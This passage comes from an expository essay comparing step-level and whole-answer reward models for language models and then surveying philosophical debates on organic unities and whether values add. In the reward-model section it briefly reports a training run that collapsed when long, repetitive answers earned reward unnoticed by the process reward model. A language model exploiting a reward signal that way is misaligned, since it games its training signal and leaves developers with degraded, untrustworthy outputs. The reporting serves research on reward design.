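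With this credit, accuracy reached 64.4%. It was 29.8% with evenly spaced cuts and 2.4% with random cuts, so badly placed cuts were much worse than using no segment scores. The usefulness of segment scores depended heavily on finding the right parts to score, perhaps because a fragment that starts in the middle of a calculation can be impossible to judge as a step.

Nikulkov's method needs no cuts. It trains the reward model so that its score at any token predicts the final score, given the text so far. Two terms join the usual loss for fitting comparisons:

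- (score at this token − score at the last token)²
- (score at this token − score at the next token)²

In each term, the later score is a fixed target. The first term matches how reinforcement learning trains value estimates from complete returns, and the second matches temporal-difference learning.

For the largest network, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% when only the first half of each answer was used, while accuracy on complete answers hardly changed (93.5% and 93.6%). Nikulkov also gave a reward model a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. The score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the correct numbers followed.

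The changes in score from one token to the next add up to the final score by construction, as in RUDDER, so they are not evidence of whether people value the parts of an answer separately. Nikulkov notes that each score is a forecast of how the answer will turn out, not a measure of the quality of the text so far. A clumsy opening can have a high score if the language model usually recovers from it.

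These forecasts are also less precise than labels for individual steps. Nikulkov's reward model scored 44.9 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first error in a mathematical solution. A model of similar size that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled steps scored 73.5.

### Bounded multiplication

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, combine judgements of steps by multiplying, with limits on how much any one fault can take away. A wrong final answer earns 0. For a correct one, a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and the reward is

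(share of useful steps) × (1 − λ₁ × share of mechanical steps) × … × (1 − λ₄ × share of errors) × 1/(1 + α ln(N + 1))

where N is the number of steps. Take a correct answer with seven useful steps, two redundant ones and an error. If each λ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, it earns 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.81, or about 0.48.

When the terms are multiplied, brevity only scales the value of the useful steps, whereas adding them would let a bonus for brevity make up for poor reasoning. Because each λ is below 1, no single kind of fault can reduce the reward to zero, as it could in a plain product.

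Before this stage, Liu and colleagues train the language model on hard problems broken into sub-questions. A correct answer to a sub-question earns credit only if all the earlier answers are correct. If the model gets the first and third of three sub-questions right but the second wrong, it gets credit only for the first, so the value of the third answer depends on the second.

The full method raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 66.4% on one set of training problems, but the sub-questions alone raised it to 65.9%. The multiplied reward mainly improved the writing, making answers 16% shorter and raising the share of useful steps from 61% to 65%. The comparison is with training that ignores the quality of steps, so it doesn't show whether multiplying works better than adding.

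### Qualities of a whole text

Some qualities of a text depend on how its parts fit together. Two well-written sentences can contradict each other, and repeating a good paragraph makes a text worse. Balance has the same structure as the task of the robot that must use different cloths in two rooms. If an editor wants one paragraph for a policy and one against it, in either order, no sum of separate paragraph scores can rank both balanced texts above both one-sided ones.

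Scores that account for the preceding text can handle this example and catch many contradictions and repetitions, but in practice reward models often miss them. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs collapsed within five updates when long, repetitive answers began to count as correct. The process reward model didn't flag the repetition because its training data had no examples of it. A later step can also reveal an earlier mistake. In an example from *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, a miscalculated coordinate scored 0.46 when one network read the solution forwards and 0.05 when another read it backwards.

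Systems for long writing score the complete text. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, train a language model to write thousands of words using three rewards:

- The length reward is 1 inside a target range and falls off outside it. For an essay of 2,700 to 3,300 words, a draft of 1,350 words earns 0.5.
- The writing reward comes from a model that learned from human comparisons of whole texts, and covers qualities such as fluency and coherence.
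- The format reward checks the structure and penalises repetition, because a language model could otherwise reach the target length with nearly identical paragraphs.

The researchers put the three on a common scale and average them. This is still a sum, but over qualities of the whole text instead of its parts. One weakness is that the right length can partly make up for poor writing. With these rewards, the language model's Elo rating against other models, as judged by another language model, rose from 200 to over 600. It reached about 1,400 with further pretraining and a planning stage before writing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing reward doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy, which may be easier to check one claim at a time.

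Long tasks for software agents raise the same problem. Running the tests after changing the code is useful, but not if the agent changes the code again and never reruns them. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric to score how well an agent checks its work over the whole trajectory, as well as whether it solved the task. The agent solved 69.7% of the problems in a standard software benchmark, and 73.0% when a small model trained on records of past runs chose among several attempts.

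Some direct evidence shows that judging parts well differs from judging wholes well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained on human labels for steps was the best of four at finding errors, scoring 56.5, compared with 40.1 for one trained on Monte Carlo labels. But the Monte Carlo model chose a correct answer slightly more often (65.9% versus 64.9%). On the other hand, Nikulkov's largest reward model predicted the preferred answer from the first halves of the answers 88.9% of the time, so people's preferences between ordinary chatbot answers rarely depend on something that appears only near the end. A more direct test would ask people to rate the paragraphs of an essay separately and then the whole essay, but none of these experiments did that.

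### The case for scoring parts

Labeling individual steps can provide more information than judging the whole answer. Judging a ten-step proof right or wrong has two possible outcomes, while identifying the first wrong step, if there is one, has eleven. This may explain why human labels worked so well for finding errors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, even though the reward model trained on them had 264,000 examples and the Monte Carlo model had 860,000.

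With local scores, an agent can also learn from failures. Peng and colleagues estimate how the chance of success changed during each failed run and train their agent on the stretches where that chance rose, which would get no credit if only the outcome were scored.

Steps are often easier to check as well. A reader can verify one line of algebra without following the entire proof, and can stop at the first mistake. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label solutions this way. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of the solutions it marked fully correct and 70% of those it marked flawed. But they had given the model the right final answer and detailed definitions of a good step. Without these, agreement on the solutions marked fully correct fell to 7%.

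Scoring individual steps takes less work than scoring the whole answer on some tasks but not others. Where the correct answer is known, as in much of mathematics, comparing it with the final line takes very little work, and Cheng and colleagues describe step labels as more expensive. For a 10,000-word report with no answer key, someone has to read the whole text to score it, while a fact-checker can test one claim in a few minutes. But a report can be repetitive or one-sided even if all its claims are true.

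## Is the value of a whole the sum of the values of its parts?

Some preferences that no sum can represent are mistakes, such as the choice of the longer cold-water trial. But if a whole can be better or worse than the sum of its parts, some non-additive preferences are correct. Moral philosophers have argued about this since 1903, when G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica*. Their debate is mostly about intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to.

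### Moore's organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warns against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. His first example is being conscious of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little or no value. Consciousness can't add much by itself, because people are also conscious of many things that aren't worth seeing. Yet Moore thinks that being conscious of something beautiful is very valuable. He calls a whole organic if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

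In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka (2003) notes that earlier philosophers such as F. H. Bradley had used the same idea, but says Moore stated it far more clearly.

Moore judges something's intrinsic value by asking how good or bad it would be if nothing else existed. In the last chapter, *The Ideal*, he applies this isolation test to cruelty. He imagines a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruel enjoyment, with no hope of ever thinking about anything else, and concludes that it would be worse than no universe at all.

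Moore gives two reasons to think we dislike more about this universe than the victims' pain. If the amount of pain stays the same, more delight in it makes things worse, whereas adding more of a good thing should make them better. And cruelty seems just as hateful when the pain is imaginary.

Punishment is an example in the other direction. Moore thinks that inflicting pain on a wicked person can improve matters, although the wickedness and the pain are both bad. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10, the pain −4, and their combination +6. The total is then −8, which is better than unpunished wickedness at −10. If the pain is worth −8 instead, the total is −12, and the punishment makes things worse. Moore accepts that too much pain would make things worse, and he leaves open whether punishment can ever make the situation positively good.

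### Two ways to depart from the sum

Moore insists that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. Hurka gives the example of two things that are worth 5 each on their own and 15 together. On Moore's view, each is still worth 5, and the other 5 belongs to the combination. The alternative is that the parts change in value. One of them might be worth 10 when it occurs with the other, so the parts' values inside the whole would add up to 15.

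Kant held a view of the second kind about happiness, which he thought was good only in someone with a good will (Heathwood 2013, *Organic Unities*). Christine Korsgaard has defended this kind of conditional value more recently, and Dancy argues in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that even intrinsic value can vary with context. According to Fletcher's *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism* (2010), Dancy also thinks that a part can contribute less than its full value to a whole. If so, even the values the parts have inside the whole need not add up to the value of the whole.

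The standard test case is pleasure in another person's pain. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, imagines that John enjoys Mary's pain. For illustration, he gives John's being pleased a value of +5 and John's being pleased at Mary's pain a value of −10. Suppose that Mary's pain is real and worth −20. The overall value can then come about in several ways:

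| View | John's pleasure | Mary's pain | The combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 5 | −20 | 0 | −15 |
| Moore | 5 | −20 | −15 | −30 |
| The pleasure changes value | −10 | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| The pain changes value | 5 | −35 | 0 | −30 |

The simple sum implies, awkwardly, that John's enjoyment improves the situation from −20 to −15. The other three views imply that it makes the situation worse, and all three give the same amount.

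Hurka has shown that this agreement is always possible. Let a and b be worth v(a) and v(b) on their own, and let h be the value that Moore assigns to their combination. The whole is then worth

v(a) + v(b) + h = [v(a) + h] + v(b)

The left side is Moore's version. On the right, the value of a has changed by h, and the combination adds nothing. The translation also works in reverse, since all the changes in the parts can be added up and assigned to the combination. So judgements about how good a whole is cannot decide between the two views.

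The conditional view is like a reward that depends on history. It keeps the sum but lets each term depend on the rest of the whole. It also has the same problem as dividing a score among steps, since h could go to either part or be split between them in any proportion.

### What remains in dispute

The two views disagree about what intrinsic value can depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) traces Moore's version of organic unities to his belief that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things. If a feeling of pleasure could be the same whether or not anyone was suffering, its value would have to be the same in both cases. Moore therefore needs the combination of pleasure and suffering to explain why cruelty is bad. W. D. Ross shared Moore's belief, while A. C. Ewing thought intrinsic value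 could depend on some relations.

They also disagree about how to discover what is good. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* points out that the isolation test isn't reliable if values change with context, because something that is good alone may not be good when combined with other things. The article also raises the question of why John's pleasure should become bad instead of Mary's pain becoming worse. Moore doesn't have to choose, since he assigns the extra badness to the combination. Noah Lemos, who defends Moore, thinks this is a serious problem for the conditional view, because a view that explains the value of a whole by the changed values of its parts should provide a non-arbitrary way to tell which parts changed and by how much.

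In John's case, we can say which part changes in value, because his pleasure is about Mary's pain, while her pain isn't about his pleasure and she may not even know of it. But in many other wholes the parts are symmetrical. If two colours look good together, there seems to be no reason to say that one of them in particular has improved.

Dancy's argument for conditional value relies on a link between values and reasons. Suppose a patch of colour is worthless alone but essential to a great painting. On Moore's view it is still worthless in the painting, though we have a strong reason to preserve it. This is awkward for Moore if our reasons to protect something should match its value. But Campbell Brown claims in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) that this link favours Moore.

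Brown also argues that Moore's view is simpler because it gives each thing only one value. Fletcher replies with an example of a man who enjoys believing that someone admires him. His pleasure seems better if the admiration is real than if the other person loathes him. Dancy can say that the pleasure is worth 5 in the first case and −5 in the second. Moore has to keep the pleasure at 5 and value each combination separately. Fletcher's illustrative values for the combinations are 20 with real admiration, 3 with indifference and −10 with loathing. Whenever Dancy has to give the pleasure a new value in a new context, Moore has to give a value to a new whole, so neither view is simpler.

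Perhaps the best reason to keep both views is that they suit different moral attitudes. Hurka thinks Moore's version better expresses the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. On Moore's version, someone can regard the prisoner's pain as fully bad and still approve of the justice of the punishment, whereas on the conditional view the pain itself becomes less bad. The conditional view seems to fit cruelty better, since few people would say that John's enjoyment is a good thing that happens to be part of something terrible.

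The principle that both views support also blocks an argument for hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good. Even if no activity is worth anything unless someone enjoys it, it doesn't follow that all the value comes from the enjoyment. Bradley rejected this inference before Moore did. Suppose reading a poem without pleasure is worth 0, a mindless pleasure is worth 1, and reading a poem with pleasure is worth 10. The pleasure is then necessary for the reading to have value, but it doesn't account for all of that value.

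### Have we described the parts correctly?

An apparent organic unity can disappear when we describe its parts more carefully. *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) examines theories on which a good life combines something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. Derek Parfit suggested that each might have little or no value without the other, which looks like a clear case of an organic unity.

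But the combination has extra value only if the pleasure is taken in the activity. Someone who reads poetry without enjoying it, while enjoying a piece of chocolate, has both the activity and a pleasure but doesn't gain the extra value. Hurka argues that this value depends on whether an attitude fits its object, and that the fit is objective because it doesn't depend on any further attitude of the reader's.

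Suppose reading poetry is worth 2, an ordinary pleasure is worth 1, and enjoying the poetry while reading it is worth 8. If we describe the second part only as "a pleasure", the parts sum to 3, which is 5 less than the whole. If we describe it as "pleasure in poetry", it could be worth 6 by itself, and the parts would sum to 8. Hurka concludes that theories of this kind may not need organic unities, although he does not rule them out.

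This reply is legitimate because the object of a feeling is part of what the feeling is. Hurka criticises Moore for dividing an attitude into a thought and a separate emotion, which makes the attitude seem to have parts that we can evaluate independently.

The reply works less well when the extra value depends on a connection between two things. Hurka discusses an example of Parfit's in which someone devotes their life to saving Venice. Many people think this life goes better if the person's efforts help to save the city than if Venice survives for unrelated reasons. The efforts and the city's survival are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the efforts helped cause the survival. To keep treating the value of the whole as a sum, we would have to count this causal connection as another part with its own value.

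Ross objected that the way the elements of a whole are related can't fairly count as another element. Zimmerman agrees about physical objects, but thinks the question is harder for states and events, because an instance of a relation might be part of a larger state.

Zimmerman considers several hidden parts that might explain why John's cruel pleasure is worth −10 when his being pleased is worth 5. One candidate is Mary's pain, real or imagined, with a value of −15. But if the pain stays at −15, any increase in John's pleasure should raise the total, which conflicts with Moore's point about delight. A better candidate is John's having an inappropriate emotion, because that can get worse as his pleasure grows. But to know that the emotion is inappropriate, we have to know that it is pleasure and that its object is pain, so the description of this one part still contains the interaction between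 them.

### Do the parts have any value of their own?

Zimmerman's preferred reply is that the simple state of John's being pleased has no intrinsic value, not even a value of zero, because the description leaves out too much, such as whether the pleasure is innocent or cruel. He calls such a state evaluatively inadequate. If value belongs only to the fuller state of John's being pleased at Mary's pain, the bad whole contains no good part, and the example no longer shows that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

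He supports this with the idea that we should welcome whatever is intrinsically good. When John enjoys Mary's pain, there seems to be nothing to welcome, not even the bare fact that he is pleased.

Lemos objects that Zimmerman has misused the isolation test. He says we should consider the state of being pleased by itself, without thinking about whether the pleasure is innocent or cruel. Zimmerman answers that people confuse being pleased with being *just* pleased, meaning pleased in a way that is neither appropriate nor inappropriate. He grants that being just pleased may well be good, but John isn't just pleased, so that state is not part of his cruel pleasure.

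Lemos also asks us to compare one person's being pleased with another's being in pain, knowing nothing else about either. Surely we should prefer the pleasure, which suggests that both states have value. Zimmerman replies that we prefer it for the sake of the more detailed states it could consist in. On a simple form of hedonism, for instance, any pleasure of a specific strength and length is good and any pain of a specific strength and length is bad, so the pleasure is better whichever detailed states the two descriptions refer to.

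This answer is weaker if pleasures can also be bad. The unspecified pleasure could then be a cruel one, and the unspecified pain could be compassion, which many philosophers think is good. If we still prefer the pleasure, as Lemos expects, it is hard to see how the preference could rest on details we don't know. It could rest on what pleasures and pains are usually like, but then we are no longer considering the two states by themselves.

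Compassion itself is harder for Zimmerman to explain. A person who feels pain at another's suffering is in a bad state, but many people think the compassion makes the situation better. It seems right to regret the pain and to approve of the response, so Zimmerman accepts for the sake of argument that the pain has negative value. He then relies on a hidden part again, suggesting that the appropriateness of the emotion is a separate good that balances the pain. He has no argument that the two values match, but knows of no good reason to deny it.

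Even where Zimmerman's reply succeeds, the claim that a whole's value is the sum of its parts' values can lose most of its content. He describes a range of possible theories, and on the most holistic of them only the entire world has value. Such a theory has no organic unities in his sense, because no smaller part has a value that could conflict with the whole. But it also leaves no values of smaller parts to add up, so we can't use it to judge a world from its parts.

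### Can values be added?

Moore's definition compares the value of a whole with a sum, so it assumes that addition makes sense for values. Addition makes sense for lengths, and if one rod is longer than another, it stays longer when we extend both with identical rods. For addition to make sense for values, they must satisfy a similar condition, often called monotonicity, that if a is better than b, then a with c is better than b with c.

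An example from Roderick Chisholm violates additivity. Suppose that looking at a beautiful painting is slightly better than listening to a piece of music. For someone who has already looked at an exact copy of the painting, listening to the music now seems better, because two different goods are better than two similar ones. Let p be the value of seeing the original painting, m the value of hearing the music and c the value of seeing the copy. The first judgement requires p > m. If values add, the second requires m + c > p + c, and therefore m > p, which contradicts the first.

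No additive scale fits these judgements, so there is no sum of the parts' values that the whole could exceed. No additive scale fits the cup-and-coffee preferences either.

Moore's example of consciousness of beauty counts against addition only if the sizes of the values matter, and not just their order. Suppose a world with neither beauty nor consciousness is worth 0, a world with only one of them is worth 1, and a world in which someone is conscious of beauty is worth 100. These values don't add up, but changing 100 to 2 makes them additive and preserves the ranking. Cruelty is stronger evidence against addition. If pleasure makes things better when its object is someone's happiness but worse when its object is someone's pain, no change to the numbers that preserves the ranking can make them additive.

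Someone who accepts conditional value could try to restore monotonicity by saying that the music becomes better than the painting once the person has seen the copy. But we could equally say that the copy is worth more when music follows it, and then the ranking of the parts still wouldn't match the ranking of the wholes. We have no independent reason to prefer the first explanation.

An example from Sven Danielsson makes the difficulty clearer. Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes, and Beth is punished. Her crime together with her punishment is less bad than Alf's crime together with her punishment, since punishing the guilty is better than punishing the innocent. To restore monotonicity, we would have to say that Beth's crime became less bad because she was punished. It is more natural to say the punishment is less bad because she committed the crime, but then two equally bad crimes combine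 with the same punishment to give unequal results. We can still choose numbers that add up in each case, but the ranking of the parts no longer determines those numbers in the way that the ranking of rods determines numbers for length.

Values may also be too vague to add exactly. Zimmerman suggests using ranges, so that a state worth between 3 and 5 and another worth between −2 and −1 would together be worth between 1 and 4. Lemos doubts that we can assign even ranges accurately. Zimmerman says he doesn't know whether this is a problem in principle or only in practice, and proposes that the value of a whole might be proportionate to the values of its parts in some looser sense. That would stay close to the additive view, but it is hard to say what it would rule out.

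### When a sum costs nothing

Critics of additivity sometimes count the same thing twice. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) considers claims about the world, where one claim is part of another if the second implies the first. If the value of "X and Y" always had to be the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X" would be worth twice as much as X. But "X and X" is the same claim as X, so every claim would have to be worth 0.

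Once we add only parts that don't overlap, Brown shows that we can make almost any evaluation additive. Take Kant's view that happiness is good in the virtuous and bad in the wicked, with these values:

| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 10 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 |
| Wicked and unhappy | −1 |
| Wicked and happy | −5 |

No separate values for virtue and happiness can produce this table. But we can divide each situation differently, using claims that deny one of the four combinations:

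| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −8 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both wicked and unhappy | 3 |
| Not both wicked and happy | 7 |

In any situation, exactly three of these claims are true, and their values add up to the right total. For someone virtuous and happy, the last three are true, so the total is 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. For someone wicked and happy, the first three are true, so the total is −8 + 0 + 3 = −5.

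Brown doesn't conclude that Kant's view is additive in any interesting way. The values of the four parts have no practical importance, because no part can be true without something more specific also being true. For example, nobody can make it true that a person is not both virtuous and happy without making something more specific true about that person. Brown calls such parts incomplete. A bicycle pedal is complete because it can exist without the bicycle, and so is the introduction to a song, because a band can play it without playing the rest. Additivity matters only if some parts are complete, since we can then ask what they are worth on their own.

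### Two lives with the same days

The days of a life follow one another like the steps of a trajectory. Heathwood writes that, on the simplest view, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. David Velleman challenged this view in 1991 by comparing two lives that have the same good and bad periods in opposite orders, so that one keeps getting better and the other keeps getting worse. Many people think the improving life is better.

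Suppose two lives each have three stages, and each stage is scored by how well it goes for the person. One life scores 2, 5, 8 and the other scores 8, 5, 2. Both sums are 15, so a preference for the first life is incompatible with valuing lives by an unweighted sum of their stages.

A preference for Velleman's improving life is compatible with a weighted sum. Michael Slote argued that success in a person's prime matters more than success in childhood or old age. Weights that depend on age are still additive, because each stage contributes the same amount whatever happens in the others. Slote's pattern, with the most weight in the middle, wouldn't by itself favour the improving life, but weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 on successive stages would, making it worth 16.2 and the declining life 13.8.

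These weights are equivalent to adding a bonus for improvement to the plain sum. If the bonus is 0.2 times the rise from the first stage to the last, the lives are again worth 15 + 1.2 = 16.2 and 15 − 1.2 = 13.8. So a person can care whether a life gets better or worse and still have additive values.

The test for additivity is whether the ranking of some periods of a life stays the same when the other periods change. John Broome calls this property the separability of times, and it is preferential independence applied to the periods of a life. Velleman's pair of lives can't test for it, because that requires more than one comparison.

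A small change to the bonus does violate it. Suppose that rises earn nothing, but every fall from one stage to the next costs half its size:

| Life | Sum | Total of the falls | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2, 7, 5 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| 8, 2, 10 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| 8, 7, 5 | 20 | 3 | 18.5 |

After a poor start, another poor stage followed by an excellent one is better than a gentle decline. The gentle decline is better after a good start, because the other sequence would mean losing so much in the middle. The ranking of the last two stages depends on the first, so no weighted sum of the stages' values can reproduce it.

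Velleman's own explanation also conflicts with separability. He thinks a later event can change the meaning of an earlier one, as when a success gives a point to years of struggle. The value of the success then depends on whether it grew out of the struggle, not only on when it came.

Variety is another challenge to additivity. Heathwood reports that Chisholm and Lemos consider a life of suitably different days better than one spent repeating the same day, even if every day in both lives is equally good. On their view, whether a day of hiking would improve a life more than a day of music depends on how the person spent the other days.

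Balance between different goods can have the same effect. Hurka discusses theories on which knowledge matters more to someone who has had a lot of pleasure and little knowledge, and pleasure matters more in the opposite case. Suppose a life's value is the square root of its days of pleasure plus the square root of its days of study. After nine days of pleasure and none of study, the value is 3. Another day of pleasure raises it to 3.16, but a day of study raises it to 4. After nine days of study and none of pleasure, a day of pleasure adds more. The life's value is therefore not a sum over days, although it is a sum over the two kinds of good.

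### Do the additive replies save the sum?

As Heathwood presents it, Fred Feldman replies that people are responding to the effects of a life's shape. Improvement gives people hope, and repetition bores them. When we imagine the two lives, we may picture these feelings even though the days in the example are meant to be equally good. If we included the feelings in the value of each day, the better life would have the larger sum.

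If this reply is right, the value of a life is still the sum of the values of its days, because each day's value depends only on how that day went. There is some reason to believe it, since people misjudged total happiness in the experiment on fictional lives and may be just as bad at imagining two lives whose days are equally good.

But the reply can't explain a preference that remains when the feelings are the same. Suppose two people succeed after years of struggle, and both believe the struggle led to the success. One is right, but the other owes the success to a secret benefactor and never finds out. Their days feel the same, so anyone who thinks the first life is better is not responding to hidden feelings. Many people make the same kind of judgement about the person who helped to save Venice. An additive theorist can reject this judgement, as a hedonist would, but that gives up the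 intuition without explaining it.

Another reply is that the later days are themselves better because of how they relate to the earlier ones. A day of success might be worth 8 to someone who was handed it and 10 to someone who earned it. The values of the days then add up to the value of the life, and we don't need an extra value for its shape.

This is the conditional view again, applied to times. In the example with the falls, we can subtract half of each fall from the stage in which it happens. The stages of the life 8, 2, 10 are then worth 8, −1 and 10, which add up to 17, and those of 8, 7, 5 are worth 8, 6.5 and 4, which add up to 18.5. The sums are correct, but the dependence between stages has only moved from the value of the whole life into the values of its stages. How we rank alternatives for the last two stages still depends on the first, so times are still not separable.

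Chappell's *Value Holism* defines value atomism as the claim that what a part contributes to a whole depends only on the part's non-relational features. By this standard, the second reply is not atomist, even though it uses addition. Feldman's reply is atomist, provided that a day's value depends only on what the person feels that day.

Brown's distinction between complete and incomplete parts helps show that the second reply rules out very little. A person can die after the first stage, so we can ask what that stage would be worth as a whole life. Nobody can live the last stage without the earlier ones, so we can define its value as whatever it adds to the life so far. Any score for a finite life is then the sum of its stages' values, as it is with rewards that depend on history.

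The reply rules out some rankings when it limits which relations can affect value. In the example with the falls, a stage's value depends only on that stage and the one before it, so once we know how the second stage went, the ranking of possible third stages can't depend on the first. A theory on which success is worth more only when it fulfils a plan the person made earlier would also rule out many rankings, but it would have to take into account much earlier stages, since the plan may be decades old.

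Even then, we have to decide when the extra value occurs. If a success redeems a struggle, we could assign the extra value to the success or to the struggle, making it better than it seemed. Both choices give the life the same total, as they did for John's pleasure and Mary's pain. But if we assign the value to the struggle, how well someone's life was going at thirty may depend on what happens at sixty.
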